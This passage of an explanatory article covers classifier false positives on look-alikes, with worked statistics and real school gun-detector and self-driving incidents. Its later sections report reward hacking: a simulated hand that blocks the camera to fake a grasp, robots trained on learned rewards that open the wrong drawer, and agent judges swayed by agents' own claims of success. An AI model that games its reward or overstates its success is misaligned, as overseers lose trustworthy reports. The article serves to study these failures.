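Suppose a network gives the pair "car and cart" a similarity of 3, "car and bus" 2 and "bus and cart" 1. A softmax converts these values into probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 that each pair is the most alike, so the network picks the bus as the odd one out. If most people pick the cart instead, training moves the car closer to the bus and further from the cart.

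The available human judgements cover too few pictures to retrain a large network directly, so the team first used them to train a small addition to an existing model. The team then used this "teacher" model to generate millions of odd-one-out choices for ImageNet pictures, and trained other networks to match those choices.

*Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2024) reports the full study. The networks originally matched the majority human choice on 36 to 57 per cent of triplets from broadly different categories, compared with 33 per cent expected from guessing. After training, they matched it on 66 to 69 per cent. Accuracy on ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that networks often misclassify, rose by up to 9.5 percentage points.

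The main results do not include a false-positive rate on look-alikes. The closest measure is a set of triplets that test the boundaries between categories. Ordinary classifiers and models trained on image-text pairs scored between 82 and 94 per cent on these before the method was applied, close to the 89 per cent agreement among people, so there was little room for improvement. The method may help with objects that share parts but differ in function, since it moves broad groups such as furniture and vehicles apart. It may also help with chance resemblances. Muttenthaler and colleagues found that one network originally placed lizards near plants and fruit with similar colours, textures or backgrounds, and that the training moved them closer to other animals.

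Matching human judgements is less promising for depictions and replicas. In the experiment by Bracci and colleagues, people's arrangements partly grouped cow-shaped mugs with cows, so this approach could make a network more likely to accept a toy car as a car. It is also unlikely to help with differences in state, such as whether a bicycle is parked or being ridden, because the human judgements cover 1,854 kinds of object with only one picture of each.

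### Asking about each condition in turn

With a vision-language model, an operator can ask about the conditions of the written rule one at a time. For the car-park count, the questions might be:

1. Is there an object with wheels and a body?
2. Is it a real, full-sized object, and not a toy or a picture?
3. Did its makers build it to travel on the road under its own power?
4. Is it driving into the car park?

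A short program counts a vehicle only if every answer is "Yes". This method needs no training and can address all five kinds of non-instance, but only for conditions that can be checked from the picture.

Errors in the individual answers add up. If the model answers each question correctly for 97 per cent of real vehicles, and its mistakes are independent, it gives four correct answers for only 89 per cent of them. The extra questions may not help much with look-alikes. If "driving" is read loosely, a cart being pushed through the gate fails only the third condition. If the model wrongly answers "Yes" to that question for 20 per cent of carts, it will count up to 20 per cent of them, whatever else the operator asks. A toy car fails the second condition too, but a model that mistakes the toy for a real car will probably get both answers wrong.

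Small changes in a question's wording can greatly change how often a model errs. *DASH* tested different wordings on models, using the misleading pictures found for each model with written queries. PaliGemma wrongly answered "Yes" for 86 per cent of its pictures when the question asked whether the object could "be seen in the image", but for only 35 per cent when it asked whether the object "is in the image". PaliGemma's training had included the second wording. For one version of LLaVA-NeXT, the figures were 92 and 91 per cent. The operator should therefore keep to one wording, test it on labelled pictures of carts and cars, and test it again after any change of model.

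Some evidence suggests that checking conditions separately helps. In the pedestrian test by Vats and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 did better when it checked its output against the relevant guidelines in several rounds than when it got all of them at once. That method was more elaborate than asking four yes-or-no questions, so the result doesn't show how well the simpler version would work.

### Checking for new misses

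Any of these repairs can make a classifier reject unusual members of the category along with the look-alikes. Overall recall is a poor check for this because unusual members are rare. The developers need to test the repaired classifier on a separate set of unusual members, using pictures that were not part of the repair. For the gate, the set might contain half-hidden cars, three-wheelers, cars under covers and vans with ladders on the roof.

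The *DASH* team also tried their search in reverse, to find pictures where a model answers "No" although the object is there. This could supply some unusual members of the category, but the object detector was less reliable for this search, so a person would have to confirm each picture.

Suppose the developers collect 200 unusual vehicles and run the gate detector on them before and after adding carts to its training set. The results, which are invented, are these:

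| | Found after repair | Missed after repair | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Found before repair | 144 | 26 | 170 |
| Missed before repair | 6 | 24 | 30 |
| Total | 150 | 50 | 200 |

Recall on unusual vehicles has fallen from 85 to 75 per cent. Because both versions saw the same pictures, the uncertainty depends mainly on the pictures where they differ. If b is the number of vehicles newly missed, c the number newly found and n the total, the standard error of the change is

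SE = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n = √(26 + 6 − 20²/200) / 200 = 0.027

The 95 per cent confidence interval for the fall in recall on unusual vehicles runs from about 5 to 15 points, so the fall is unlikely to be due to chance. If these vehicles make up 5 per cent of arrivals and recall on ordinary ones stays at 98 per cent, overall recall drops by only half a point, from 97.4 to 96.9 per cent, which a developer could easily overlook.

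Whether the repair is still worthwhile depends on the job. Suppose 2,000 vehicles and 200 carts pass the gate each week, and the repair reduces the share of carts that the detector mistakes for vehicles from 80 to 10 per cent. The operator then gets 140 fewer false counts a week but misses about 10 more vehicles. That is a good trade for a parking count, but it could be a bad one for a system that has to brake for unusual vehicles.

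The developers should also check whether raising the old detector's threshold would have achieved the same result. They can raise it until the old detector, like the repaired one, finds only 150 of the 200 unusual vehicles, and then test it on the same new pictures of carts. If the old detector still accepts 60 per cent of the carts while the repaired one accepts 10 per cent, the training has taught the detector to distinguish carts from cars. If both accept about 10 per cent, the repair has only made the detector stricter.

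If most of the 26 newly missed vehicles are half-hidden cars, the developers can add other pictures of half-hidden cars to the training set and retrain the classifier. They will need a new set of unusual vehicles for the next check, because they used the first set to design the repair.

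## Catching the errors after release

Once back in use, a repaired detector will process images of things that nobody put in a test set. Whether anyone hears about a new error depends more on its consequences than on how often it occurs.

| Error | Immediate result | How people find out |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless object flagged as a gun, police sent | Police search a student | Complaints and news reports |
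| Harmless object flagged as a gun, reviewer cancels | Nothing outside the security office | Someone reads the alert log |
| Cart counted as a vehicle | Total too high by one | Someone repeats the count by hand |
| Cyclist missed in a traffic survey | Total too low by one | Someone repeats the count by hand |
| Gun missed | No alert | Someone sees the gun, or its owner fires it |

Complaints are a poor guide to which errors are common. Suppose a program makes 290 miscounts and sends 10 false alarms a month. If people report half of the false alarms and one in a hundred miscounts, the developers get five reports of false alarms and about three of miscounts.

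The next four cases became known because police arrived or a car hit something. They show how a wrong label can lead to harm, but not how often it does.

### A snack bag in Baltimore County

Public schools in Baltimore County, Maryland, use Omnilert, a program that searches security-camera pictures for guns. On 20 October 2025, it mistook a 16-year-old student's Doritos bag for a gun outside Kenwood High School. Police officers pointed guns at the student, handcuffed him, and found the bag when they searched him.

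Several people had looked at the alert before that. The Baltimore Banner reported that Omnilert's monitoring team thought the image closely resembled a gun and forwarded it to the school district with a short video and the camera's location. According to Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025), the alert went out at 7:04 p.m., and the district's safety staff had reviewed and cancelled it by 7:06. At 7:17 the principal reported it to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct, and the first officer arrived at 7:23. CBS News' *Baltimore County students sue over AI system that mistook Doritos bag* places the cancellation after the search, but the district's timeline and the students' lawsuit both place it before.

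The Baltimore Banner reported that the principal had not noticed the cancellation, and that the office of Maryland's inspector general for education, which investigated, thought a user could overlook that message after enlarging the picture on a phone. The software put an object in the wrong category and the vendor's reviewers accepted the result, but the district's reviewers corrected the mistake within two minutes. The police came because of a failure of communication. A better classifier would make such failures rarer by sending fewer alerts, but staff could still miss a cancellation. Charles County's schools also use Omnilert and send alerts only to their security team.

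It is unclear what triggered the label. Omnilert's spokesman blamed the lighting, the colours on the bag and the way the student held it. The inspector general's office attributed the alert to the position and angle of the student's hand, which held an unidentified item that stuck out slightly beyond the fingers. The student saw the picture and said the item looked like a bag of chips. If the hand triggered the label, it was a context cue. Someone with access to the software could test this by erasing the item from the picture and leaving the hand.

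The inspector general's office also found no racial bias, reasoning that the software analyzes moving objects and does not factor in race. The student's grandfather, whose family is Black, still suspects bias. A detector can make more mistakes with dark skin or in poor light without having race as an input, so the office's reasoning doesn't rule out bias. Comparing false-alert rates between groups of students would be a better test.

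At first, both Omnilert and the district said the system had worked as intended. TMZ's *Baltimore School District Stands by A.I. Gun Detection System After Doritos Mix-Up* (2026) reports that after four students sued in November 2026, Omnilert apologised and said the encounter should not have happened, while the district kept the system. Omnilert also said the system was designed to flag anything that could be a firearm. The alert may have been correct by that standard, but it was a false positive if only real firearms count. Charles County's safety director likewise reports no false positives, although his team contacts parents when the system flags children playing with toy weapons.

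The only available figures on Baltimore County's alerts have the same problem, because they record what staff did about each alert rather than whether it was correct. The inspector general's office found that the system had sent thousands of alerts since 2023 and that fewer than 1 per cent required a call to the police. On that basis, The New Republic's *Cops Detained Teens at Gunpoint After AI Misidentified Bag of Chips* reports that 99 per cent were false positives. But an alert about a police officer's own gun would be correct and still need no call. The true share of false positives is probably very high, but it can't be calculated exactly from these figures.

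### A clarinet in Florida

On 9 December 2025 a system from another company, ZeroEyes, flagged a student at Lawton Chiles Middle School in Oviedo, Florida. ZeroEyes employees check each picture before an alert goes out. They approved this one, and the school locked down. The Washington Post's *A school locked down after AI flagged a gun* (2025) reports that police were looking for a man in camouflage holding a suspected weapon like a shouldered rifle. Dispatchers then told an officer that, on closer review, it might be a band instrument. He found the student in the band room with a clarinet, wearing a military costume for a dress-up day. WKMG News 6's *Why AI, and a student with a clarinet, put a Seminole County* (2025) adds that the costume included a tactical vest.

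Here the software and the vendor's reviewers made the same classification error. The costume and the pose may have misled the reviewers, and perhaps the software too. Developers usually train such systems on pictures that include people holding guns. If few of the training pictures show people shouldering other objects, the software could come to treat the pose itself as evidence of a gun. Nobody has published a test of this explanation.

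ZeroEyes did not accept that it had made an error. Its co-founder, Sam Alaimo, told The Washington Post that sending police was better than not sending them. The superintendent said the system had worked as intended, and the principal asked families to talk to their children about "pretending to have a weapon". The student told police he hadn't realised how he was holding the clarinet.

Alaimo's position makes sense as a decision under uncertainty. If a needless lockdown has cost c and a missed gunman has cost m, a reviewer who wants the lowest expected cost should send the alert whenever the probability of a gun exceeds

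c / (c + m)

If m is a thousand times c, that is about 0.1 per cent. A reviewer can therefore be right to send an alert about something that is almost certainly not a gun. Chad Marlow of the American Civil Liberties Union expects reviewers to favour sending the alert when seconds may matter. But Amanda Klinger of the Educator's School Safety Network points out that false reports bring armed police into schools and can lead people to stop taking alarms seriously, so c is larger than the harm of a lost lesson.

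ZeroEyes reports detecting more than 1,000 weapons in three years, but this count can't be used to measure precision without the number of false alerts. Jacobs, in *A Florida school went into lockdown after AI flagged a clarinet*, found that the company had released little data on false positives, and that the district, which pays $250,000 for the service, gave no figures on confirmed threats.

### A woman pushing a bicycle in Tempe

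On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), lists the label the car's software gave her at each moment. Most of the labels came from lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, so the software was not an appearance-based classifier in the strict sense.

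| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---:|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating | Stationary or along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
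| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane and path |

The label "vehicle" was wrong. "Bicycle" was half right under Rasch and Pai's rule, which also requires the label "pedestrian", and the software never used that one.

The predictions were wrong partly because the program discarded the object's earlier positions whenever the label changed, so it treated a woman who had been walking for several seconds as stationary. When the label stayed the same, the program assumed that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would follow the lane, which is reasonable for a ridden bicycle but not for one that somebody is pushing across the road. Even the label "pedestrian" might not have led to a correct prediction, because the program did not assign pedestrians the goal of crossing outside a crosswalk. It could still predict a crossing from their speed and direction if the label persisted.

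The software's labels were only part of what went wrong. When it recognised the emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact, it delayed braking for a second, as Uber had designed it to do because of worries about false alarms. The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road while she looked at her phone, and listed Uber's inadequate safety procedures among the contributing factors.

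Uber later changed the program to keep an object's history when its label changes and to allow for people crossing anywhere. In Uber's own simulation of the crash, newer software recognised a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time.

Developers can also find errors by searching their logs for tracked objects that were labeled a vehicle at one moment and a bicycle at another. An object can't change from one to the other, so at least one of the labels is wrong. This search doesn't require waiting for a crash or asking a person to look at every picture.

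### A pickup towed at an angle

In February 2024, Waymo filed a recall over two collisions in Phoenix on 11 December 2023. A tow truck was pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle, so that the pickup lay across a turning lane and a traffic lane. A driverless Waymo car hit the pickup from behind. The tow truck kept going, and a few minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Nobody was hurt.

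Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024) explains that the software "incorrectly predicted the future motion of the towed vehicle" because the pickup and the tow truck persistently pointed in different directions. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), which covers 444 vehicles, gives the same account but leaves the space for the cause blank. Neither document mentions a wrong category, so on Waymo's account there is no reason to count this as a look-alike error. The case does show how quickly an error can recur when every car in a fleet runs the same software. Waymo began installing a fix on 20 December and finished on 12 January, before it filed the recall.

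### When outputs become training labels

A system in use produces thousands of new pictures from the camera it works with, and developers want to train on them. Labelling them by hand is slow, so developers may use the detector's own outputs as labels. If nobody checks those outputs, training on them can reinforce the detector's errors.

The toy vehicle detector gave a shopping cart a probability of 0.88. If its output, "vehicle", is used as the training label, the cart adds −ln 0.88, or 0.13, to the loss, and training reduces this by pushing the probability closer to 1, which strengthens the mistake. With the correct label, the cart would have served as a near-miss negative, adding 2.1 to the loss and pushing the probability down.

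Suppose the gate camera records 100 carts and the detector accepts 80 of them. If the retrained network can reproduce all the old labels, it will still accept 80. If it can't tell the 80 from the other 20, the loss is lowest when it gives every cart a probability of 0.8, and with a threshold of 0.5 it will accept all 100. If the old detector had accepted only 20, the new one would reject all 100. Training the detector on its own outputs can improve it on kinds of picture it mostly gets right while making it worse on carts.

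Keeping only confident outputs is not a reliable safeguard. A cut-off of 0.9 would exclude the toy detector's cart but keep the office chair, which scored 0.95. The wrong labels also make later repairs harder. If the developers add 60 carts with correct labels to the 100 with automatic ones, half of the carts in the training set still have the label "vehicle", so they should remove or correct the automatic labels as well.

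Using the outputs as test labels is worse still, because the old detector would then score 100 per cent however many carts it accepted.

Human decisions can also make bad labels if they were about something other than what the object was. If a vendor trained on its reviewers' decisions to send alerts, the snack bag and the clarinet would both enter the training set labeled as guns. Reviewers should record what the object was separately from whether they sent an alert.

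### Auditing a sample of positive outputs

An operator can find errors that nobody reports by regularly checking a random sample of the detector's positive outputs. For the gate, the procedure might be:

1. Save each positive output with the whole frame, some video from before and after, the time, the score and the software version.
2. Combine repeated detections of the same thing into one event, and draw events at random from the whole month. Investigate complaints separately, because adding them to the sample would distort the estimate.
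3. Have two people judge each event independently by the written rule, without seeing the score. Let them answer "cannot tell".
4. For each non-instance, record which of the five kinds it is.
5. Add the confirmed look-alikes to the test set. Some can go into the training set instead, but pictures of the same cart should not go into both.

Reviewers often can't judge a detection from the cropped image alone. In the Kenwood case, the reviewers who cancelled the alert had a video and the camera's location, though the sources don't show which of these helped. At the gate, the rule excludes a car that comes back out within five minutes, so the people checking also need the exit camera's recording. More context can also mislead, as the camouflage may have done in Florida, so reviewers should decide what the object is before considering its surroundings.

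Suppose the detector reports 8,500 vehicles in a month and the operator checks 400 of them. The results here are invented.

| Judgement | In the sample | Estimated monthly total |
|---|---:|---:|
| Vehicle arriving to park | 364 | 7,700 |
| Shopping cart (another function) | 26 | 550 |
| Car that turned round (wrong state) | 8 | 170 |
| Picture of a car on a poster (depiction) | 2 | 40 |

Precision is 91 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 88 to 94. The detector therefore adds roughly 530 to 1,000 false vehicles a month. The carts are clearly the main problem. The figure for posters is very rough, because two posters in a sample of 400 are consistent with anything from about 5 to 150 a month.

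If two people each judge 400 events at 30 seconds per event, they need 6 hours and 40 minutes in total. Settling 40 disagreements at three minutes each adds two hours. Halving the margin of error would take four times as many events. The operator also has to store footage of identifiable people and should set a date for deleting it. The extra work would be small for Baltimore County's schools, because staff already review the alerts and would only have to record what each object was.

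### Errors an audit misses

Reviewing a sample of a classifier's positive outputs cannot reveal the instances it missed. On 22 January 2025, a student at Antioch High School in Nashville shot and killed a classmate while the school's Omnilert gun-detection system was running. The company told Undark that the gun had not been in view of any camera running gun detection (*As More Schools Turn to AI Weapons Detection, Questions Persist*, 2026). A survivor has since sued the company, according to Futurism's *Company Behind AI School Surveillance System in Major Trouble*. If the company's account is right, the classifier never received an image of the gun, and no audit of its alerts could have revealed the gap in camera coverage.

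Checking a sample of the pictures the classifier didn't flag would find some misses, but slowly. If one in 1,000 of these pictures contains a missed vehicle, people have to check about 3,000 to have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. The gate operator would do better to compare the classifier's count with ticket sales or a one-hour count by hand. A school has no independent record of guns to compare with, but it can stage tests with replicas at different distances and angles. The results will apply only to the positions it tries.

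The audit also measures precision but not the false-positive rate, which would require knowing how many carts passed in total. Like a small test set, it can miss rare look-alikes. A kind that makes up 0.1 per cent of positive outputs has only a 33 per cent chance of appearing in a sample of 400. If both people mistake a good replica for the real thing, the audit will count it as a correct detection.

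Errors that occur after classification need a different check from a label audit. Someone auditing Waymo's labels would presumably have marked the towed pickup as correct, because it was a vehicle. At Kenwood, the audit would have recorded one false positive that staff had cancelled within two minutes. Somebody would have had to follow the alert to the end to find out that police came anyway.

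## When a system is rewarded for the classifier's score

People don't push shopping carts past the gate camera in order to be counted, but a robot rewarded for the detector's reports might. Suppose the operator buys a robot attendant that earns a reward whenever the detector reports a vehicle in a space. Its developers train it with reinforcement learning, in which a program tries many behaviours and makes those that earn more reward more frequent. Pushing a cart into a space is easier than attracting a car, so training could produce a robot that fills the car park with carts. The detector would then make more mistakes because it would see far more carts, even though it would judge each one as well as before.

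### Picking at random and picking the highest score

Suppose a classifier accepts 110 outcomes. A hundred are real successes with scores of at most 0.97, and ten are look-alikes with scores of 0.99. Someone who picks an accepted outcome at random gets a look-alike 9 per cent of the time, but someone who picks the highest-scoring outcome always gets one. Raising the threshold to 0.98 would reject all the real successes and keep all the look-alikes.

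Suppose a program draws n accepted outcomes from a large supply and keeps the one with the highest score. If look-alikes make up a share q of the supply and always outscore real successes, the program keeps a look-alike unless all n are real successes. The probability that it keeps a look-alike is therefore 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

| Outcomes compared | Look-alikes are 9% of accepted outcomes | Look-alikes are 0.1% |
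|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 9% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 61% | 1% |
| 100 | over 99% | 10% |
| 1,000 | over 99% | 63% |
| 5,000 | over 99% | 99% |

Making look-alikes rarer helps only until the search gets larger. It matters more whether real successes or look-alikes get the top scores. If no look-alike scored above 0.95 and some real successes reached 0.97, the highest-scoring outcome would always be real once the search was large enough to include one of those successes.

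### Yudkowsky's smiling faces

In 2001 Bill Hibbard proposed that simple machines should learn to recognise human happiness from faces, voices and body language. Developers would then build the result into more intelligent machines as their goal. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, objected that a sufficiently powerful machine might fill the galaxy with tiny molecular smiley faces. His argument in *Magical Categories* (2008) has roughly these steps:

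1. Any set of labelled pictures fits many categories, as with wheels and vehicles. A black-and-white picture of 256 by 256 pixels has 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ possible versions, and every way of dividing these into members and non-members is a possible category.
2. Which category a machine learns depends on how it generalises, as well as on the labels.
3. People exclude molecular smiley faces because of what they want the machine to do, and the pictures do not contain that reason. Someone sorting artworks might happily say that the Mona Lisa is smiling.
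4. The training pictures include no molecular smiley faces, so no label counts against a category that includes them.
5. A machine that becomes able to make such faces, and whose category includes them, can get a higher score by making them than by pleasing people.
6. Tests during development would not reveal this, because a weak machine can get smiles only by pleasing its programmers.

The first four steps show only that a machine could learn the wider category. How likely that is depends on how real networks generalise. Yudkowsky also argues that even a perfect detector of human smiles would be a bad goal, because a powerful machine could fix people's faces in a permanent smile. Better recognition would not answer this objection, because it concerns the choice of category.

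Hibbard replied that by the time anyone could build such a machine, its recognition would be better than a person's, and tiny pictures of smiley faces would not fool it. In the comments on the essay, Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested that forming reliable deep abstractions may be the key to intelligence, though he agreed that happy faces were too shallow a goal. Language models now support part of Hibbard's reply, since they can explain why molecular smiley faces are not what he had in mind.

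Rob Bensinger, another commenter, answered that developers may have to set the goal while the machine is still too weak to understand human values. He added that the machine may come to understand them later and still pursue the same goal. A further commenter objected that this assumes developers keep later learning from changing the goal. The disagreement is partly about whether the classifier that supplies the reward keeps learning, and that classifier would also need correct labels to learn from.

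Katja Grace, an AI researcher, has offered image generators as a reason for optimism, because they learn from examples to produce normal human faces even though nobody has written down a full definition of a face. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replied that one should ask for the most face-like thing possible. A generator produces typical samples of what it learned, whereas a system optimised for a score produces whatever scores highest. The results can be very different, since maximising part of an ordinary network's score produces meaningless noise.

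Defenders of the analogy answer that a system can combine a score with a model of what is typical. *DASH* did something similar when it optimised a generator's inputs instead of individual pixels. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, use a standard formula for this compromise:

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(r/β)

Here r is the score, and a smaller β means stronger optimisation. In the example of the 110 outcomes, suppose every real success scores 0.97. The share of look-alikes is then 9 per cent for a very large β, 42 per cent for β = 0.01 and 85 per cent for β = 0.005. Staying close to typical outcomes therefore helps, but also limits how far the system can improve on what it already does. Grace's example is good evidence that networks can learn the category of faces, but weak evidence that their scores remain reliable when another system searches for the highest score.

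### A hand in front of the camera

Human judges can also accept look-alikes. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind trained simulated robots using people's choices between pairs of short video clips. A network learned to predict the choices, and its predictions served as the reward. A simulated hand that was meant to grasp a ball instead learned to move between the camera and the ball, so that it only appeared to be holding it.

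If people prefer clips that look like a grasp to clips of obvious failure, training makes the movements that produced the preferred clips more frequent, without requiring any intention to deceive. A more accurate model of the people's choices would not have helped, because the choices were wrong. The team added lines to the scene that made depth easier to judge. The case is a single example and gives no error rate.

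### Robots that work on the wrong object

Vision-language models now often replace the human judges. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues, 2026) tested whether one of them, Qwen3-VL-8B, could tell when a simulated robot had completed its task. The researchers cut three successful demonstrations into clips that ended at different moments. In a can-moving task, the model correctly judged the task complete in every clip that showed it finished, but it also did so in 26.1 per cent of the unfinished ones, often because the robot had merely picked up the can. In a nut-fitting task, a robot trained on the model's answers collected more and more reward without ever succeeding.

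The team then had a model rewrite the instruction and kept the version with the best value of

share of failures rejected + 0.01 × share of successes accepted

Missed successes mainly slow a robot's learning, but false positives can teach it the wrong behaviour. For the can, the new instruction reduced false positives to zero but accepted only 68.8 per cent of the finished clips. These figures come from the same clips that the team used to choose the instruction, so they are probably too favourable. But robots trained with the new instructions generally succeeded more often. On a real robot that had to put a lid on a pot, the success rate after about 100 episodes was 20 per cent higher than with the original instruction.

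A simpler precaution is to require more confidence before accepting a run. *VLAW* (2026) reports that a model's yes-or-no answers were too often "yes", and that accepting a run only when the probability of "yes" was above 0.8 substantially reduced false positives among 40 hand-labelled runs. Such a threshold filters out false successes with middling scores, but not those with the highest scores.

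Other teams have trained models to score robots. *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) introduced one that rates videos from 1 to 5. *Robometer* (2026) introduced another and compared the two by training a real robot with each. The robot's success rate rose from 20 per cent to 55 with RoboReward and to 85 with Robometer. RoboReward often gave top marks when the robot picked up the wrong object. Robometer's developers ran the comparison, which used only 20 trials per result.

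Robometer made a similar mistake. Luo and colleagues used it to train a simulated robot to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. The look-alike is a run in which the robot opens the upper drawer instead. They trained the robot's control program five times with Robometer's score as the reward, and five times with the simulator's record of whether the robot had completed the task. They then tested each trained program in 512 runs.

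| | Opened the middle drawer | Failed and opened the upper drawer |
|---|---:|---:|
| Before training | 17.2% | 14.1% |
| Trained on Robometer's score | 27.4% | 25.0% |
| Trained on the simulator's record | 31.1% | 15.7% |

A developer who looked only at the first column would conclude that Robometer was working. The effect also appeared on a physical robot, where the share of wrong-drawer failures rose from 8.3 per cent to 24.2 per cent after training on Robometer's score, with 120 trials before training and 120 after.

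Wrong-drawer failures became more frequent even though their average score was slightly lower than that of successes. Before training, successes averaged 0.64, wrong-drawer failures 0.61 and all runs together 0.32, which implies an average of about 0.18 for the remaining failures. According to the formula with β, weak optimisation makes a kind of outcome more frequent if its average score is above the overall average. Successes and wrong-drawer failures were both well above it, so both replaced the other failures. Under stronger optimisation, the very highest scores matter more, and in some of the team's other experiments wrong-object failures then displaced successes as well.

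An ordinary accuracy check would have missed the problem. Robometer's AUC for separating successes from all failures was 0.85, but for separating them from wrong-drawer failures it was only 0.54, barely better than chance. Wrong-drawer failures made up about 17 per cent of all failures, so the easier cases dominated the total:

0.83 × 0.91 + 0.17 × 0.54 = 0.85

Accuracy seems useful for choosing between reward models. In simulation, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues found a correlation of 0.83 between a reward model's accuracy on held-out videos and the success of robots trained with it. But the study measured success, which also rose in the drawer experiment, so it does not show that the more accurate models avoided wrong-object failures.

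Luo and colleagues found a fix that works in simulation. After each run, they moved every object that the instruction did not mention back to its starting position, re-rendered the images and gave them to Robometer. Opening the upper drawer then earned no reward. Success rose by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.9, much as they did with the simulator's own record. Someone training directly on a physical robot cannot reset the scene in this way.

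### Software agents that claim to have finished

Developers also use vision-language models to judge agents that operate websites and computer programs. *AgentRewardBench* (2025) reports that only 61 to 65 per cent of the runs GPT-4o mini judged successful had succeeded, depending on what information it received about each web page.

*OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 newer and older judges on 1,019 recorded runs, 57 per cent of which were failures. Three people labelled each run, and two senior reviewers settled disagreements. The last column covers a subset of difficult cases, mostly runs the labellers had disagreed on.

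| Judge | Successes accepted | Failures accepted | Difficult failures accepted |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude-Opus-4-8 | 91.1% | 11.1% | 30.3% |
| GPT-4o | 96.8% | 31.0% | 82.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 99.8% | 53.7% | 98.5% |

Together, the judges wrongly accepted three times as many runs as they wrongly rejected. The best judge cost about $100 for the whole set. At that price, a million verdicts would cost nearly $100,000, so developers have a reason to use cheaper judges that accept more failures.

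The judges relied heavily on the agent's written account of its actions and reasoning. Removing this text lowered accuracy by 7.2 points and changed 22.7 per cent of verdicts, while giving the judge different screenshots changed accuracy by less than half a point. Because the agent writes the account, training on such a judge could reward it for claiming success more convincingly. This experiment used recorded runs and did not test that.

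Imperfect judges can still be useful in training. *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation* (2026) describes agents that learned from a model's verdict on the final screenshot. Their success rate rose by about 7.5 points with the raw verdicts and by 12.6 with a correction for the judge's errors. *SeekJudge* (2026) claims that its judge matched or surpassed hand-written rules as a reward, measured by success on new tasks. Those rules are also flawed, so a judge that matches them may still produce false positives.

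Corrections for random errors can over-reward failures when an agent can find the errors. In one standard version, a judge accepts a share t of successes and a share f of failures, and the corrected reward is (v − f)/(t − f), where v is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". With t = 0.9 and f = 0.2, the average reward is 1 for successes and 0 for failures. But a look-alike that the judge always accepts receives 1.14, more than the average success.

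*Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026), a survey, describes two other defences. One accepts a run only if repeated verdicts are unanimous, and the other trains the judge on the agent's own recent runs. Requiring unanimity helps less when the verdicts share the same errors, and Sun and colleagues found that strong judges tended to fail on the same difficult runs. The survey describes keeping a judge reliable under sustained optimisation as an open problem.

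### What a test has to measure

An error rate from sampled pictures remains a fair estimate while new pictures come from the same source and nothing selects them by score. If a system instead picks one of n accepted outcomes from that source, the probability that it picks a look-alike is at most n times the share of look-alikes among accepted outcomes. With a share of 0.1 per cent, the risk is at most 1 per cent for the best of ten, but the limit rises to 100 per cent for the best of a thousand. The limit no longer applies once training produces new kinds of outcome. Each full training run in the drawer experiment used 5,040 attempts, and the robot's behaviour changed along the way.

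Developers can check for this problem before training by testing the classifier on the untrained system's own attempts. Luo and colleagues label between 120 and 512 of these attempts and compare the average score of the look-alikes with that of the outcomes they could replace. In nine studies, this comparison correctly predicted whether training on the classifier's score would lead to more wrong-object outcomes than training on the true result. The team made seven of the predictions in advance. In one task, where a robot had to stack a red cube, they predicted which of three arrangements would lead it to stack the wrong cube more often. Stacks of the wrong cube rose from 20 to 69 per cent in that arrangement and fell to zero in the other two. The check can't detect a look-alike that the untrained system never produces.

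The developers therefore also need to train a trial version against the classifier, at least as hard as they plan to train the real one, and have people judge the highest-scoring results. The judges need evidence that the classifier does not have, such as a second camera angle. At the car park, someone would have to walk round the spaces the robot had filled and see what was in them. If none of 60 independent results is a look-alike, the true share of look-alikes is probably below 5 per cent for that amount of training. More training could still find new ones, so the checks have to continue throughout training.
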